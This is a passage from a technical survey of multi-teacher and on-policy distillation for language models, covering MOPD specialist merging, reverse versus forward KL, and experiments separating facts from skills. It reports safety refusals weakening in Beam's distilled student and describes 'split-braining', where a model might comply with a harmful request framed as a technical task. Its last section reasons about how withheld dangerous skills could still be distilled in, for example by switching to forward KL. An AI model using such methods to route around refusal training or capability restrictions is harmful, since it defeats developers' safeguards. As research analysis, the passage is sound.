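When each of the 20 holders has two classes, only about four have seen any given class, and the other 16 outweigh them. Weighting nearly doubles the accuracy in this case, but it remains far below the 75% that either method reaches when each holder has nine classes.

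In the most extreme split, each of ten holders has data for only one class. A model trained only on frogs can answer "frog" to everything, and averaging ten such models is close to useless. In *FedCC*, Ye, Ayan and colleagues (2026) tested 15 existing methods, and none got above 12.7% accuracy, where guessing gives 10%. They then added an "unknown" class, which each holder's model learned from unlabelled public images. The more probability a model put on "unknown" for an image, the less weight its prediction received. Accuracy rose to 67.3%, but this is for all ten models combined, not a single student.

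Both remedies need a set of public images that covers all the classes. For holders without one, *CRAD* (2026) describes the question of how much to trust each teacher as still largely open.

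## Merging specialist language models into one student

Deciding which teacher to trust is much easier for a company that trained all the teachers itself. It knows which domain it trained each one in, so it can send each training prompt to the teacher for that domain.

Companies train separate specialists because reinforcement learning needs a different kind of reward in each domain. A simple program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but a software task needs a sandbox to test the model's code. Training in one domain can also make a model worse in another. In *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on a test of tool use fell from 63.9% to 54.1% after it was trained to follow detailed instructions.

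Separate specialists avoid this damage, but users want one model that does everything. *MOPD* (Ma, Wei et al., 2026) describes how Xiaomi's MiMo team builds one with multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD). The team first fine-tunes a base model on a broad mix of examples. It then trains several copies of the fine-tuned model by reinforcement learning, each in a single domain, to produce the specialists. Finally, it takes a fresh copy of the fine-tuned model as the student and trains it on text the student generates, with the specialists as teachers. Different groups can train the specialists in parallel, and if one run fails, they restart only that run.

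Other developers adopted the method within months. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 among the models trained this way, and RLHF Book's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* reports more than ten specialists each for DeepSeek-V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra. Sending the teachers' full probabilities between machines involves a lot of data, because each position in a text needs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, which can have over 150,000 tokens. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, DeepSeek-V4's developers instead send the teacher's internal activations, which are much smaller, and calculate the probabilities on the machines that train the student.

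### One training step

Write $p_S$ for the student's probabilities and $p_d$ for those of the specialist in domain $d$. For a prompt $x$ from that domain and an answer $y$ that the student writes, the loss is the reverse KL at each token, averaged over the answer:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim p_S}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_d(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

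Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$.

In each step, Ma and colleagues drew 2,048 prompts, of which 35% were mathematics, 35% instruction following and 30% software engineering. The student generated one answer to each prompt, and the specialist for that domain computed the probability it would have given each token in the answer. The training signal for a token was the specialist's log-probability minus the student's, which is the usual on-policy penalty with its sign reversed.

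Suppose the prompt asks for 17 × 24 and the student writes "17 × 20 + 17 × 4 = 340 + 58", where 58 should be 68. With made-up probabilities, and treating each number as one token, the signals look like this:

| Token the student wrote | Student's probability | Specialist's probability | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| "20" (splitting 24 into 20 + 4) | 0.30 | 0.60 | +0.69 |
| "340" | 0.95 | 0.97 | +0.02 |
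| "58" | 0.40 | 0.001 | −5.99 |

Training makes "20" more likely, leaves "340" almost unchanged and makes "58" much less likely. Ma and colleagues limit each signal to between −5 and 5, so "58" would count as −5. The loss doesn't reward correct final answers, so the student gets this correction without anyone checking its answer.

The signal for "58" doesn't show the student that 68 is correct. A variant of the loss compares the student and the specialist on the specialist's 64 most likely tokens at each position, which would almost certainly include 68, but this variant did slightly worse.

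### How much of each gain the student recovers

A raw score doesn't show how well the merging worked, because some specialists improve far more than others. Ma and colleagues therefore measure the share of the specialist's gain that the student recovers:

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{base}}{\text{specialist} - \text{base}}$$

"Base" is the score of the starting model. If the starting model scores 40, the specialist 70 and the student 64, the student has recovered 24 of the 30 points, a share of 0.8. A student that matches its specialist gets 1, and one that scores below the starting model gets a negative number. The measure is unreliable when the specialist gained little. If the specialist gained only 2 points, a 1-point fluctuation in the student's score changes the share by 0.5.

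Ma and colleagues tested MOPD on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters, against five other ways of combining the same three domains:

| | Mathematics | Following instructions | Software engineering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPD | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Reinforcement learning on all domains at once | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Adding up the specialists' weight changes | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
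| Fine-tuning on the specialists' answers | 0.81 | 1.01 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Reinforcement learning on one domain after another | 0.57 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Averaging the specialists' weights | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

MOPD has the best average and the most even results. But almost two-thirds of its lead over training on all domains at once comes from software engineering, where it solved 50.4% of the problems and the other method solved 48.8%. That gap is 8 problems out of 500, and each model tried each problem once, so it could easily be due to chance. In mathematics, the two methods were 0.2 points apart.

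The difference in speed is much clearer. MOPD matched its specialists after about 25,000 instruction-following samples and 30,000 software samples, while training on all domains at once needed 150,000 to 180,000 samples per domain to get close.

In a second round, Ma and colleagues trained new mathematics and instruction specialists from the finished student and distilled them back into it. This raised the average recovered share, measured against the original specialists, from 0.94 to 0.99.

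In tests of MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters, the student beat its specialists on five of seven benchmarks. On HMMT, a set of competition mathematics problems, the starting model scored 76.9%, the specialist 82.6% and the student 84.4%. On the other two benchmarks, IFBench (instructions) and SWE-bench Verified (software), the student recovered 84% and 88% of the specialist's gain over the starting model. A student that only copies its teacher shouldn't systematically beat it, but this one may also have been trained with a reward for correct outcomes. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) gives a version of the loss that adds such a reward to the specialist's signal.

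### Comparison with pooled training and adding weights

Wu and colleagues compared the three main options under equal conditions. They trained specialists in mathematics, science, coding, instruction following and tool use from two Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They then combined the specialists either by MOPD or by adding their weight changes. For the third option, they trained one model on the pooled data without using specialists.

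To add weight changes, subtract the starting weights $\theta_0$ from each specialist's weights $\theta_i$, then add a scaled sum of the differences back to the starting weights:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \lambda \sum_i (\theta_i - \theta_0)$$

Wu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.6. Averaging the weights of five specialists is the same as setting $\lambda$ to 0.2, which keeps only a fifth of each specialist's change. Averaging recovered about a quarter of the specialists' average gain with the smaller model and a sixth with the larger one. Ma and colleagues averaged three specialists and recovered a third. But a larger $\lambda$ is not always better. At $\lambda = 1$, the larger model's answers were more than three times as long as at 0.3, and about two-thirds of them included written-out reasoning that the model was set not to produce.

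These are the main results, with mathematics averaged over two sets of competition problems:

| | Starting model | Specialist | MOPD | Pooled training | Added weight changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4B | 51.1% | 55.4% | 54.4% | 56.0% | 58.3% |
| Following instructions (IFBench), 4B | 30.3% | 49.0% | 47.3% | 39.8% | 41.0% |
| Tool use, 4B | 63.9% | 72.2% | 72.4% | 71.3% | 71.8% |
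| Mathematics, 8B | 16.8% | 39.6% | 39.1% | 46.5% | 42.4% |
| Following instructions (IFBench), 8B | 25.9% | 42.8% | 42.8% | 37.9% | 37.0% |
| Tool use, 8B | 58.6% | 64.9% | 62.2% | 65.6% | 63.5% |

Averaged over all eight tests, the three methods are within 1.4 points of each other for each model, but they differ far more within individual domains. Training in mathematics, science or coding also improves the other two, and training on mathematics alone raised the science score by about 5 points. A model trained on the pooled data benefits from this, while an MOPD student copies a mathematics specialist that never trained on science. Instruction following gets no such help from the other domains. It made up only 19% of the pooled data, and training on that data recovered 0.51 of the specialist's gain on IFBench for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.71 for the 8-billion-parameter model.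 MOPD recovered 0.91 and 1.00, respectively.

With MOPD, the larger student recovered only 0.57 of the specialist's gain in tool use, less than with either of the other methods. This is an exception to Wu and colleagues' conclusion that MOPD stays close to its teachers in every domain. The small share of tool-use prompts (12%) doesn't explain the shortfall, because the smaller student had the same share and recovered the full gain.

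Adding weights works as well as it does because the specialists' changes hardly overlap, so one rarely undoes another. The cosine similarity between two changes is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. In a middle layer of the larger model, it was 0.05 for mathematics and science, and at most 0.003 for any pair that included instruction following or tool use.

MOPD takes relatively little compute once the specialists exist. Training the five larger specialists took 4,670 GPU-hours, and MOPD took another 899. Pooled training took 3,138 GPU-hours in total, so it requires the least compute for a developer with no specialists.

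Wu and colleagues also tested whether these methods give the smaller model new abilities. With one attempt at each competition problem, the merged models clearly beat the starting model. With 32 attempts, counting a problem as solved if any attempt was right, none of them did measurably better than the starting model. So the specialists had mostly become more reliable at solving problems that the starting model could already solve sometimes, and the student learned this reliability from them. The test covered only one kind of problem and one small model, but it suggests that a developer who wants a skill the base model lacks entirely will need a teacher from somewhere else.

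Developers can also combine weight merging with distillation. *Mint-Agent* (2026) describes a finance model whose developers merged the weights of two specialists and then used MOPD to repair the damage from merging. For specialists that handle images as well as text, *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) reports that merging weights closed 67% of the gap to the teachers before any distillation. It also cites a study in which well-tuned training on text generated by the specialists did as well as MOPD. Ma and colleagues found that MOPD did better, so the advantage of on-policy training may depend on how carefully the alternative is tuned.

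### Domains that learn at different speeds

In the Qwen3-30B-A3B experiment, each batch of 2,048 prompts included about 717 on instruction following and 614 on software engineering. With this mix, the student reached the level of the instruction-following specialist after about 35 steps and that of the software engineering specialist after about 49. After step 35, about a third of each batch still consisted of instruction-following prompts, from which the student had little left to learn.

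*D^3-MOPD* deals with this by changing the mix of prompts during training. MOPD already calculates the reverse KL for every domain, so a separate program can track how far the student is from the teacher in each domain and how fast it is improving, then request more prompts from domains with room to improve. *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) keeps the mix and instead rescales each domain's training signal. On Qwen3.5 students with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters, this method had the highest total score of the multi-teacher methods compared.

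The length of the answers also affects how much influence each teacher has. Ma and colleagues average the loss within each answer first, so a long answer counts as much as a short one. For Beam, Reflection averaged the loss over all the tokens in a batch, so a coding attempt of 20,000 tokens has 40 times the weight of a chat answer of 500 tokens. This gives the coding teacher more influence than its share of the prompts alone would give it.

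### Teachers that disagree

Sending each prompt to one specialist prevents most direct conflicts between teachers. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the instruction specialist scored only 54.1% on tool use, but the smaller student scored 72.4% because that specialist never supervised a tool-use prompt. But all the updates change the same weights, so learning from one specialist can still damage what the student learned from another. *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision* (2026) has the other teachers score the same answer too. Their agreement with the chosen specialist affects how much each token counts, and their scores constrain updates that would harm their own domains.

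Some prompts belong to two domains. A request to automate an office task, for example, calls for both technical skill and close attention to the user's wishes. Reflection handled such prompts for Beam by choosing the teacher at random for each attempt. If teacher A has probability $r$ of being chosen and teacher B has probability $1-r$, the expected loss at a given position is

$$r\,\mathrm{KL}(p_S \,\|\, p_A) + (1-r)\,\mathrm{KL}(p_S \,\|\, p_B)$$

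and the student that minimises it has probabilities proportional to

$$p_A(a)^{r}\; p_B(a)^{1-r}$$

This is a weighted geometric mean. Suppose that for some borderline request, A complies with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.001, and each refuses otherwise. An ordinary average would give a 45% chance of complying, while the geometric mean with $r = 0.5$ gives 9%. A teacher that gives an answer a probability near zero can therefore nearly rule it out, even if the other teacher gives it a high probability. This protects refusals if B is the careful teacher, but a teacher that almost never refuses can suppress refusals in the same way.

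### Whether Beam's safety training reached the student

Reflection merged two specialist teachers into Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. The agentic teacher was trained in coding, mathematics, science and search, and the alignment teacher in conversation, safety and admitting when it doesn't know. Coding and science prompts always went to the agentic teacher, safety and conversation prompts always went to the alignment teacher, and instruction-following and long-document prompts were split evenly between the two.

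The student was first fine-tuned on both teachers' training data and on answers the teachers had written. It still performed worse than the teachers, so Reflection used MOPD to close the gap, with no reward for correct answers.

| | Agentic teacher | Alignment teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (coding) | 43.4 | – | 40.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (coding) | 62.2 | – | 67.1 |
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 97.3 | – | 96.9 |
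| IFBench (following instructions) | – | 77.3 | 79.3 |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 66.3 | 78.0 | 78.7 |
| AA-Omniscience (knowledge and admitting ignorance) | 0.2 | 10.7 | 11.3 |

This comparison doesn't include the student before MOPD, so it can't be used to calculate a recovered share. But the last row shows that a teacher's habits can pass to the student along with its skills. The agentic teacher did very badly on this test, and the student still did slightly better than the alignment teacher.

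Safety behaviour transferred less completely. Reflection had trained the alignment teacher by reinforcement learning on a mix of harmful and harmless requests. This training raised the rate of refusing harmful requests by 8.3% and lowered the rate of answering harmless ones by 10.5%, compared with the fine-tuned model before it. During MOPD, these changes partly reversed, with refusals of harmful requests falling by 4.4% and answers to harmless ones rising by 9.9%.

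If each change is relative to the stage before, the student kept a little over 40% of the teacher's extra refusals of harmful requests, but only about 16% of its unwanted refusals of harmless ones. Reflection saw the same reversal in earlier versions of the model. A plausible cause is that the student uses the same weights for safety and for everything it learns from the agentic teacher, which had no comparable safety training. The released model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and answers 81.5% of harmless ones. Testing only the safety teacher is not enough, because the merged model may refuse less.

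### Split-braining

A student with two teachers could also learn when to imitate each one without combining them. It might reason like the agentic teacher when a prompt looks like a coding task and behave like the alignment teacher when it looks like conversation. The Beam report calls this split-braining. This would be a serious safety problem because a model that refuses a dangerous request in conversation might comply when the same request is framed as a technical task.

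Reflection tested for split-braining by embedding hard reasoning problems in conversational prompts. The student's reasoning didn't get significantly worse, although the report gives no figures. But while building the test, Reflection found that its models sometimes didn't respond to small changes to a prompt, such as a request for a different output format. Reflection had to add stronger conversational cues to the prompts before the models behaved like the alignment teacher. It concludes that some features tied to the agentic teacher's prompts are deeply ingrained.

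The agentic teacher's skill carried over to conversation, but some of the alignment teacher's behaviour didn't reliably carry over to technical prompts. Transfer to technical prompts matters more for safety, but these hybrid tasks measured reasoning rather than refusals. A more direct test would be to make the same harmful request in a conversational and a technical style and compare the refusal rates.

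### When the teachers come from somewhere else

Nearly all these teachers began as copies of the student or of its close relatives. Yumo Xu, who reviewed four developers' reports on MOPD, notes that teachers usually share a vocabulary and ancestry with the student. A shared vocabulary matters because the loss compares probabilities token by token. If one model treats "distillation" as a single token and another splits it in two, their probabilities can't be matched token for token.

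The result also depends on whether the teacher and student share a common ancestor. Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger and stronger model from the same family, and changed nothing else. The student's mathematics score, averaged over two sets of problems, fell from 50.0% to 48.6%, whereas it had risen to 58.4% with the original specialist. With the variant that uses the 64 most likely tokens, training collapsed after about 18 steps and the final score was below 1%.

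The new teacher's probabilities were much further from the student's, with a starting reverse KL of about 0.19 per token, compared with 0.04 for the original specialist. The student therefore wrote many tokens that were unlikely under the teacher, and the signal mostly penalized what it wrote. Its mathematics got worse as its writing became less varied.

However, a student may still be able to learn from unrelated models. Thinking Machines Lab's student did well after first training on another model's text, and *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* describes a similar short warm-up for teachers from separate training pipelines. Ma and colleagues did not prepare their student in this way for the larger teacher.

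Another solution is to copy only what the specialist learned in its extra training. Song and Zheng describe a method called Δ-MOPD, which builds a target from logits:

$$z_{\text{target}} = z_{\text{student, start}} + (z_{\text{teacher}} - z_{\text{teacher, start}})$$

The term in brackets is the change that specialist training made to the teacher's logits. Adding it to the student's original logits gives a target that leaves out any differences between the two models from before that training. If the student and teacher started from the same model, the two starting terms cancel and the target is just the teacher's logits. The method requires access to the teacher from before its specialist training and a vocabulary shared by both models.

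Safety behaviour can also pass between models with separate pretraining. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) used SafeLM-1.7B, whose developers had built safety into its pretraining, to teach SmolLM2-1.7B, which had ordinary pretraining. On-policy distillation gave the student much of the teacher's resistance to attacks and largely preserved the student's usefulness. Training on the teacher's text worked less well, and sometimes left the student less safe than ordinary safety training did. Both models are small and the same size, so the result may not extend to large ones.

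When the vocabularies differ, the simplest option is to use the teachers' text. Cui, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *The Whole Is Greater Than the Sum of Its Parts*, present COMPACT, a method for learning from several unrelated models. Each teacher writes out its reasoning for the same question, and the student trains on all of these texts, with a weight for each one. Three scores determine the weight:

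- Adaptability is higher when reading the reasoning makes the student more confident in the correct answer, especially at words such as "therefore".
- Consensus is higher when the student's internal representation of the text resembles those of the other teachers' texts.
- Difficulty is higher when the student finds the text improbable, and it lowers the weight.

A softmax turns the combined scores into weights. At a temperature of 1, three teachers with combined scores of 1, 0 and −1 would get 67%, 24% and 9%.

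Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with this method and compared it with several others, including MoT, which merges weights:

| | MATH500 (mathematics) | StrategyQA (commonsense) | GPQA-Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 77.2% | 68.7% | 30.3% |
| MoT | 81.6% | 66.8% | 37.9% |
| COMPACT | 82.7% | 72.9% | 46.4% |

COMPACT scores only about a point higher than MoT in mathematics. Its lead is larger on commonsense and science questions, which Cui and colleagues used to test whether the student's reasoning carried over to other subjects.

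COMPACT's weights are less suited to a skill that only one teacher has. If one teacher solves a problem with a method the others lack, its text gets a low consensus score, and the student may also assign the unfamiliar method a low probability. The adaptability score can make up for this if the reasoning clearly leads to the correct answer, but calculating that score requires knowing the answer in advance. When it doesn't make up for this, COMPACT has some of the same bias against rare skills as the votes in PATE. MOPD avoids this bias by sending every prompt that needs the skill to the teacher that has it.

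## An experiment that separates skills from facts

Merging specialists raises a student's test scores, but the scores don't show whether the student learned new facts, got better at using facts it already knew, or both. Solving a competition problem requires a model to know certain facts and combine them in the right order. Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, built an artificial task that separates knowing facts from combining them.

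### Random tables, chains and trees

In this experiment, a fact is a lookup table that takes two digits and returns a third. Tang and Yang filled the 100 entries of each table at random, so a model can't work out one entry from the others and has to memorise them all. To apply a table to two four-digit numbers, the model looks up each pair of digits in the same position. Table 1 turns 1 and 5 into 8, 2 and 6 into 4, 3 and 7 into 9, and 4 and 8 into 5, so $1234 \circ_1 5678 = 8495$, where $\circ_1$ means applying table 1.

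A skill is a way of combining tables the model already knows. In a chain, each step uses the result of the step before it. In a tree, the model works out separate branches and joins them later. Here are a chain and a tree with the same eight numbers and seven tables:

| Step | Chain | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1234 \circ_1 5678 = 8495$ | $1234 \circ_1 5678 = 8495$ |
| 2 | $8495 \circ_2 9012 = 7688$ | $9012 \circ_2 3456 = 9508$ |
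| 3 | $7688 \circ_3 3456 = 7701$ | $8495 \circ_3 9508 = 7122$ |
| 4 | $7701 \circ_4 7890 = 2436$ | $7890 \circ_4 2468 = 3507$ |
| 5 | $2436 \circ_5 2468 = 8325$ | $1357 \circ_5 8024 = 5086$ |
| 6 | $8325 \circ_6 1357 = 6416$ | $3507 \circ_6 5086 = 8064$ |
| 7 | $6416 \circ_7 8024 = 9196$ | $7122 \circ_7 8064 = 3761$ |

The prompt shows the whole calculation in brackets, and the model writes out the steps. In the last step of the tree, the model has to go back to 7122, which it wrote in step 3.

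Tang and Yang made 25 tables and fine-tuned four small language models, the students, on 20 of them. The students had 0.6 to 7 billion parameters and trained on single lookups and chains but never on trees. The Qwen3-4B student solved every seven-step chain in the test but only 1.8% of the trees.

The teachers were copies of each student. Further training taught one copy the five held-out tables, another trees over the 20 known tables, and a third both. A fourth, unchanged copy served as a control because it had nothing new to teach. Each student then learned from one teacher by on-policy distillation with reverse KL, in three passes over 20,000 prompts.

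These are the averages over the four models:

| Test | Extra training of the teacher | Student, one attempt | Student, at least one of 32 attempts | Control, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees with unseen shapes | Trees | 79.10% | 88.11% | 0.72% |
| Single lookups in held-out tables | Held-out tables | 13.12% | 15.74% | 0.03% |
| Chains of held-out tables | Held-out tables | 0.54% | 2.58% | – |

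A tree with seven steps can take 429 shapes. Tang and Yang kept 128 of them out of both the teachers' training and the distillation, so a student that solves these has learned to handle trees in general. Facts transferred much less well, even though each held-out entry came up about 450 times on average in every pass. Students of the teacher that had both the tree skill and the new tables learned to handle trees but couldn't reliably recall the tables.

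The scores make the failure on facts look more complete than it was, because an answer counts only if all four digits are right. The Qwen3-4B student got 10.95% of single lookups right. If its errors on the four digits were independent, it got about 58% of the digits right, compared with 10% for guessing. In one example, it wrote 0135 when the answer was 8135. A seven-step chain needs 28 correct digits, so a student that got 95% of digits right would finish only 24% of the chains. Reverse KL probably taught a fair part of the tables, but not reliably enough to be useful.

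The skill may also be less new than it looks, because all four models had probably seen a lot of bracketed arithmetic before Tang and Yang trained them on chains. The teacher may have partly revived an ability that training on chains had suppressed.

### What forward KL changes

Tang and Yang then varied the direction of the KL and whose text the student trained on. This had the following effect on single lookups in the held-out tables:

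| Text written by | Objective | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Reverse KL | 10.95% | 32.95% |
| Student | Forward KL | 54.10% | 94.10% |
| Teacher | Forward KL | 54.05% | 93.00% |

With forward KL, who wrote the text had almost no effect on how well the student learned the facts, but it had more effect on the skill. Training on the student's own text made correct solutions to unseen trees more probable in all four comparisons and raised accuracy in three. Forward KL did almost as well as reverse KL on trees, where the Qwen3-4B student solved 76.4% and 76.8% respectively.

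When a student misses an unfamiliar fact, reverse KL pushes it only weakly towards the right answer, though the penalty can be large. Tang and Yang argue instead that there is almost no penalty.

Training adjusts the student's logits. With $z_a$ for the student's logit for token $a$, and $p_S$ and $p_T$ as before, the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{reverse KL}}{\partial z_a} = p_S(a)\left(\ln\frac{p_S(a)}{p_T(a)} - \text{reverse KL}\right) \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial\,\text{forward KL}}{\partial z_a} = p_S(a) - p_T(a)$$

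A negative gradient means that training raises the logit. Suppose there are only two tokens and the teacher gives the right one 0.99. The results depend on how likely the student already finds it:

| Student's probability for the right token | Reverse KL | Its gradient | Forward KL | Its gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.62 | −1.14 | 1.14 | −0.69 |
| 0.1 | 3.82 | −0.61 | 2.22 | −0.89 |
| 0.01 | 4.50 | −0.091 | 4.50 | −0.98 |
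| 0.001 | 4.59 | −0.011 | 6.78 | −0.989 |

In the last row, both the forward and reverse KL losses are large, but forward KL pushes the right token up about 86 times as hard as reverse KL. The reverse gradient is small because it is multiplied by the student's probability for that token, here 0.001. In the first row, where the student already gives the right token a reasonable probability, reverse KL pushes harder.

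These gradients take every token at a position into account. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) gives the gradient for the version that needs less compute, in which the teacher scores only the token the student wrote. In the last row, this gradient raises the right token's logit by 6.9 (before scaling by the learning rate) when the student writes that token, which happens once in a thousand draws, and by only 0.005 in the other 999. The average over all draws is again 0.011.

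Other objectives that Tang and Yang tried on Qwen3-4B mostly fit this explanation:

- Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both models with their average, led to 9.1% on the new facts. Its gradient is also multiplied by the student's probability, and would be about −0.003 in the last row.
- EOPD, which adds forward KL only where the teacher is unsure, led to 13.7%. A teacher that knows a fact is sure of it, so the addition hardly applies.
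- ToDi, which mixes the two directions separately for each token, led to 64.3% on facts and 86.4% on trees, better than either direction alone.

However, the small gradient can't be the whole explanation. According to Tang and Yang, the trained student still spreads its probability over digits it can't tell apart. A student that gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1 would get a gradient of −0.61 under reverse KL, which is not much weaker than −0.89. This may be why the students learned some of the entries, but it doesn't explain why they didn't learn the rest.

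### News questions and competition mathematics

To see whether the same thing happens in ordinary language, Tang and Yang collected 809 questions about facts that became public in 2026, after the training data of Qwen3-4B-Base ends. They fine-tuned one teacher on the answers and another on worked solutions to competition mathematics, then distilled each into a student with reverse KL:

| | 2026 news questions | Competition mathematics |
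|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 11.25% | 17.41% |
| News teacher | 84.55% | 13.93% |
| Mathematics teacher | 12.24% | 43.78% |
| Student of the news teacher | 9.64% | 19.40% |
| Student of the mathematics teacher | 10.75% | 23.88% |

In the news experiment, the student practised on the same questions that appeared in the test, with a teacher that knew most of the answers, and still got slightly worse. The mathematics result is weaker evidence than the news result. The mathematics teacher's student solved 13 more of the 201 test problems, but the news teacher's student solved 4 more without any mathematics teacher. The mathematics teacher's student also recovered only about a quarter of its teacher's gain, by the measure from the merging experiments.

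An earlier experiment seems to contradict the news result. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct about natural disasters in 2025. The teacher was the same model with helpful text in its prompt, and the student had to match it without that text. The student gave fully correct answers to 89% of the questions, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers. It also got 98% of indirect questions right, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year. On-policy distillation can therefore teach facts. Shenfeld and colleagues derived their method with reverse KL but report that forward KL worked best in practice, so the direction of the KL may explain most of the difference between the two results.

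### New ability or easier access

Tang and Yang's result bears on a wider dispute about whether on-policy distillation gives a student new abilities or makes it more reliable at what it could already do sometimes. Researchers usually test this by allowing many attempts at each problem. A model that solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt succeeds at least once in $K$ attempts with probability

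$$1 - (1-p)^K$$

If distillation raises $p$ from 1% to 50%, the student does far better with one attempt, but its success rate with 1,024 attempts barely changes because it almost always succeeded with that many before distillation.

*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in mathematics with Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The distilled students did clearly better than the starting model with up to 64 attempts, but the starting model caught up as the number of attempts rose to 1,024. Wang and colleagues conclude that the teacher steers the student towards solutions the student could already reach.

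*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) comes to a similar conclusion for students with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. In all 27 comparisons, the student solved fewer problems in one attempt after distillation than in 32 or 48 attempts before it. This is weak evidence, since one attempt is unlikely to match that many. Stronger evidence is that at most an eighth of the improvement came from problems the student had never solved before. The share of problems that a student solved at least once in 32 or 48 attempts mostly changed little, with two clear exceptions. On the problems of the 2026 AIME competition, the 4-billion-parameter student's share rose from 40% to 70% with 48 attempts. On GSM8K, a set of easier problems, a 0.6-billion-parameter student's share rose from 74.5% to 94.5% with 32 attempts, as it learned to write its answers down.

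In the same experiments, the ability to stop reasoning hardly transferred. After distillation, the smaller students often kept reasoning until they ran out of space, even when the right value had already appeared in their text. In a typical answer of this kind, the teacher's probability of stopping never rose above about one in ten million, so the student got no signal about where to stop.

Ding and Zhang removed the teacher and gave the same penalty to each of the 20% of tokens that the student had found least likely. With Qwen3-1.7B, this improved competition mathematics about as much as distillation did. A version with larger penalties where the student was more uncertain reached 50.0%, compared with 35.1% for distillation. If a fixed penalty works about as well as a teacher, the student can't have learned much from the teacher in this case.

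This is hard to reconcile with two experiments in which the outcome depended on the choice of teacher. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter student learned nothing from a 7-billion-parameter model from the same training pipeline. The same student closed more than 80% of the gap to another teacher, which was no larger than the student and scored slightly lower than the 7-billion-parameter model, but had gone through extra reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues conclude that a teacher must offer something the student has not already learned in training.

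In *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used the same pair of teachers to test whether the student simply learns correct solutions. They distilled on 7,000 problems that both teachers had got wrong. The student taught by the teacher with extra training still improved from 25.5% to 31.6% on six mathematics tests. The other teacher brought no improvement, even on problems it had solved. Yang and colleagues argue that the student learns where to keep several lines of reasoning open and which alternatives to consider. When they gave one teacher another's pattern of certainty and doubt but kept the first teacher's own preferences among tokens, that change alone improved the student.

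*Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence for both sides. In all eight pairs of student and teacher, the student scored higher after distillation when given one attempt. When given the largest number of attempts, three of the four mathematics students scored lower than before, one of them falling from 73.3% to 65.4%. Both coding students improved from 52.3%, one to 59.5% and the other to 70.1%.

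The students that Ge and colleagues tested on factual questions also improved when allowed 1,024 attempts, from 29.1% to about 38%. This doesn't show that they learned many new facts, because they improved by only about a point when allowed one attempt, and a student that varies its guesses more will get more right answers in 1,024 attempts.

The papers' results are more consistent with each other than their conclusions are. Most of the experiments used mathematics, which the students had already seen in training, so distillation had more room to make existing skills more reliable than to add new ones. The 32-attempt test of merged specialists also suggested this. By contrast, Tang and Yang chose a skill that their students almost never showed, and the gain remained with 32 attempts. In Li and colleagues' experiments, nearly all the benefit came from tokens that both models already ranked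 among their 16 most likely. A student can therefore learn a new way of working if it already gives each token involved a reasonable probability, but it will have more trouble learning an answer to which it gives almost none.

### A restricted skill made of facts and method

None of these experiments involved a dangerous skill, so what follows is inference. Many dangerous skills need both facts, such as exact quantities and settings, and method, such as ordering steps and working out why one failed. If a developer had kept both out of a model and someone then distilled a specialist into it with reverse KL, the method would probably transfer better than the facts.

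This gives a developer little protection. Anyone who has the teacher's token probabilities can switch to forward KL, which taught facts well with almost no loss on the skill. Someone who has only the teacher's text trains in the forward direction anyway. The student can also get facts from a document that a user pastes into the prompt, or from soft targets, which can leak facts that the training data never states.

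Withholding only the facts is therefore risky if the method remains. Withholding only the method may work better in principle. For example, one of Tang and Yang's student models, after learning the new tables with forward KL, recalled the facts in a tree correctly but worked through them from left to right and got the wrong answer. In practice, planning and troubleshooting are also useful in harmless work, so a developer can hardly remove them from a general assistant, and a teacher trained in a harmless subject might supply them.

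A student could also learn the facts from one teacher and the method from another. Tang and Yang did not test this, because each of their students had a single teacher. They found that learning facts and learning trees changed the weights in almost unrelated directions, with cosine similarities of 0.004 to 0.046. The weight changes of merged specialists overlapped just as little, and those specialists combined well, so the facts and method of a restricted skill might also combine without much interference.

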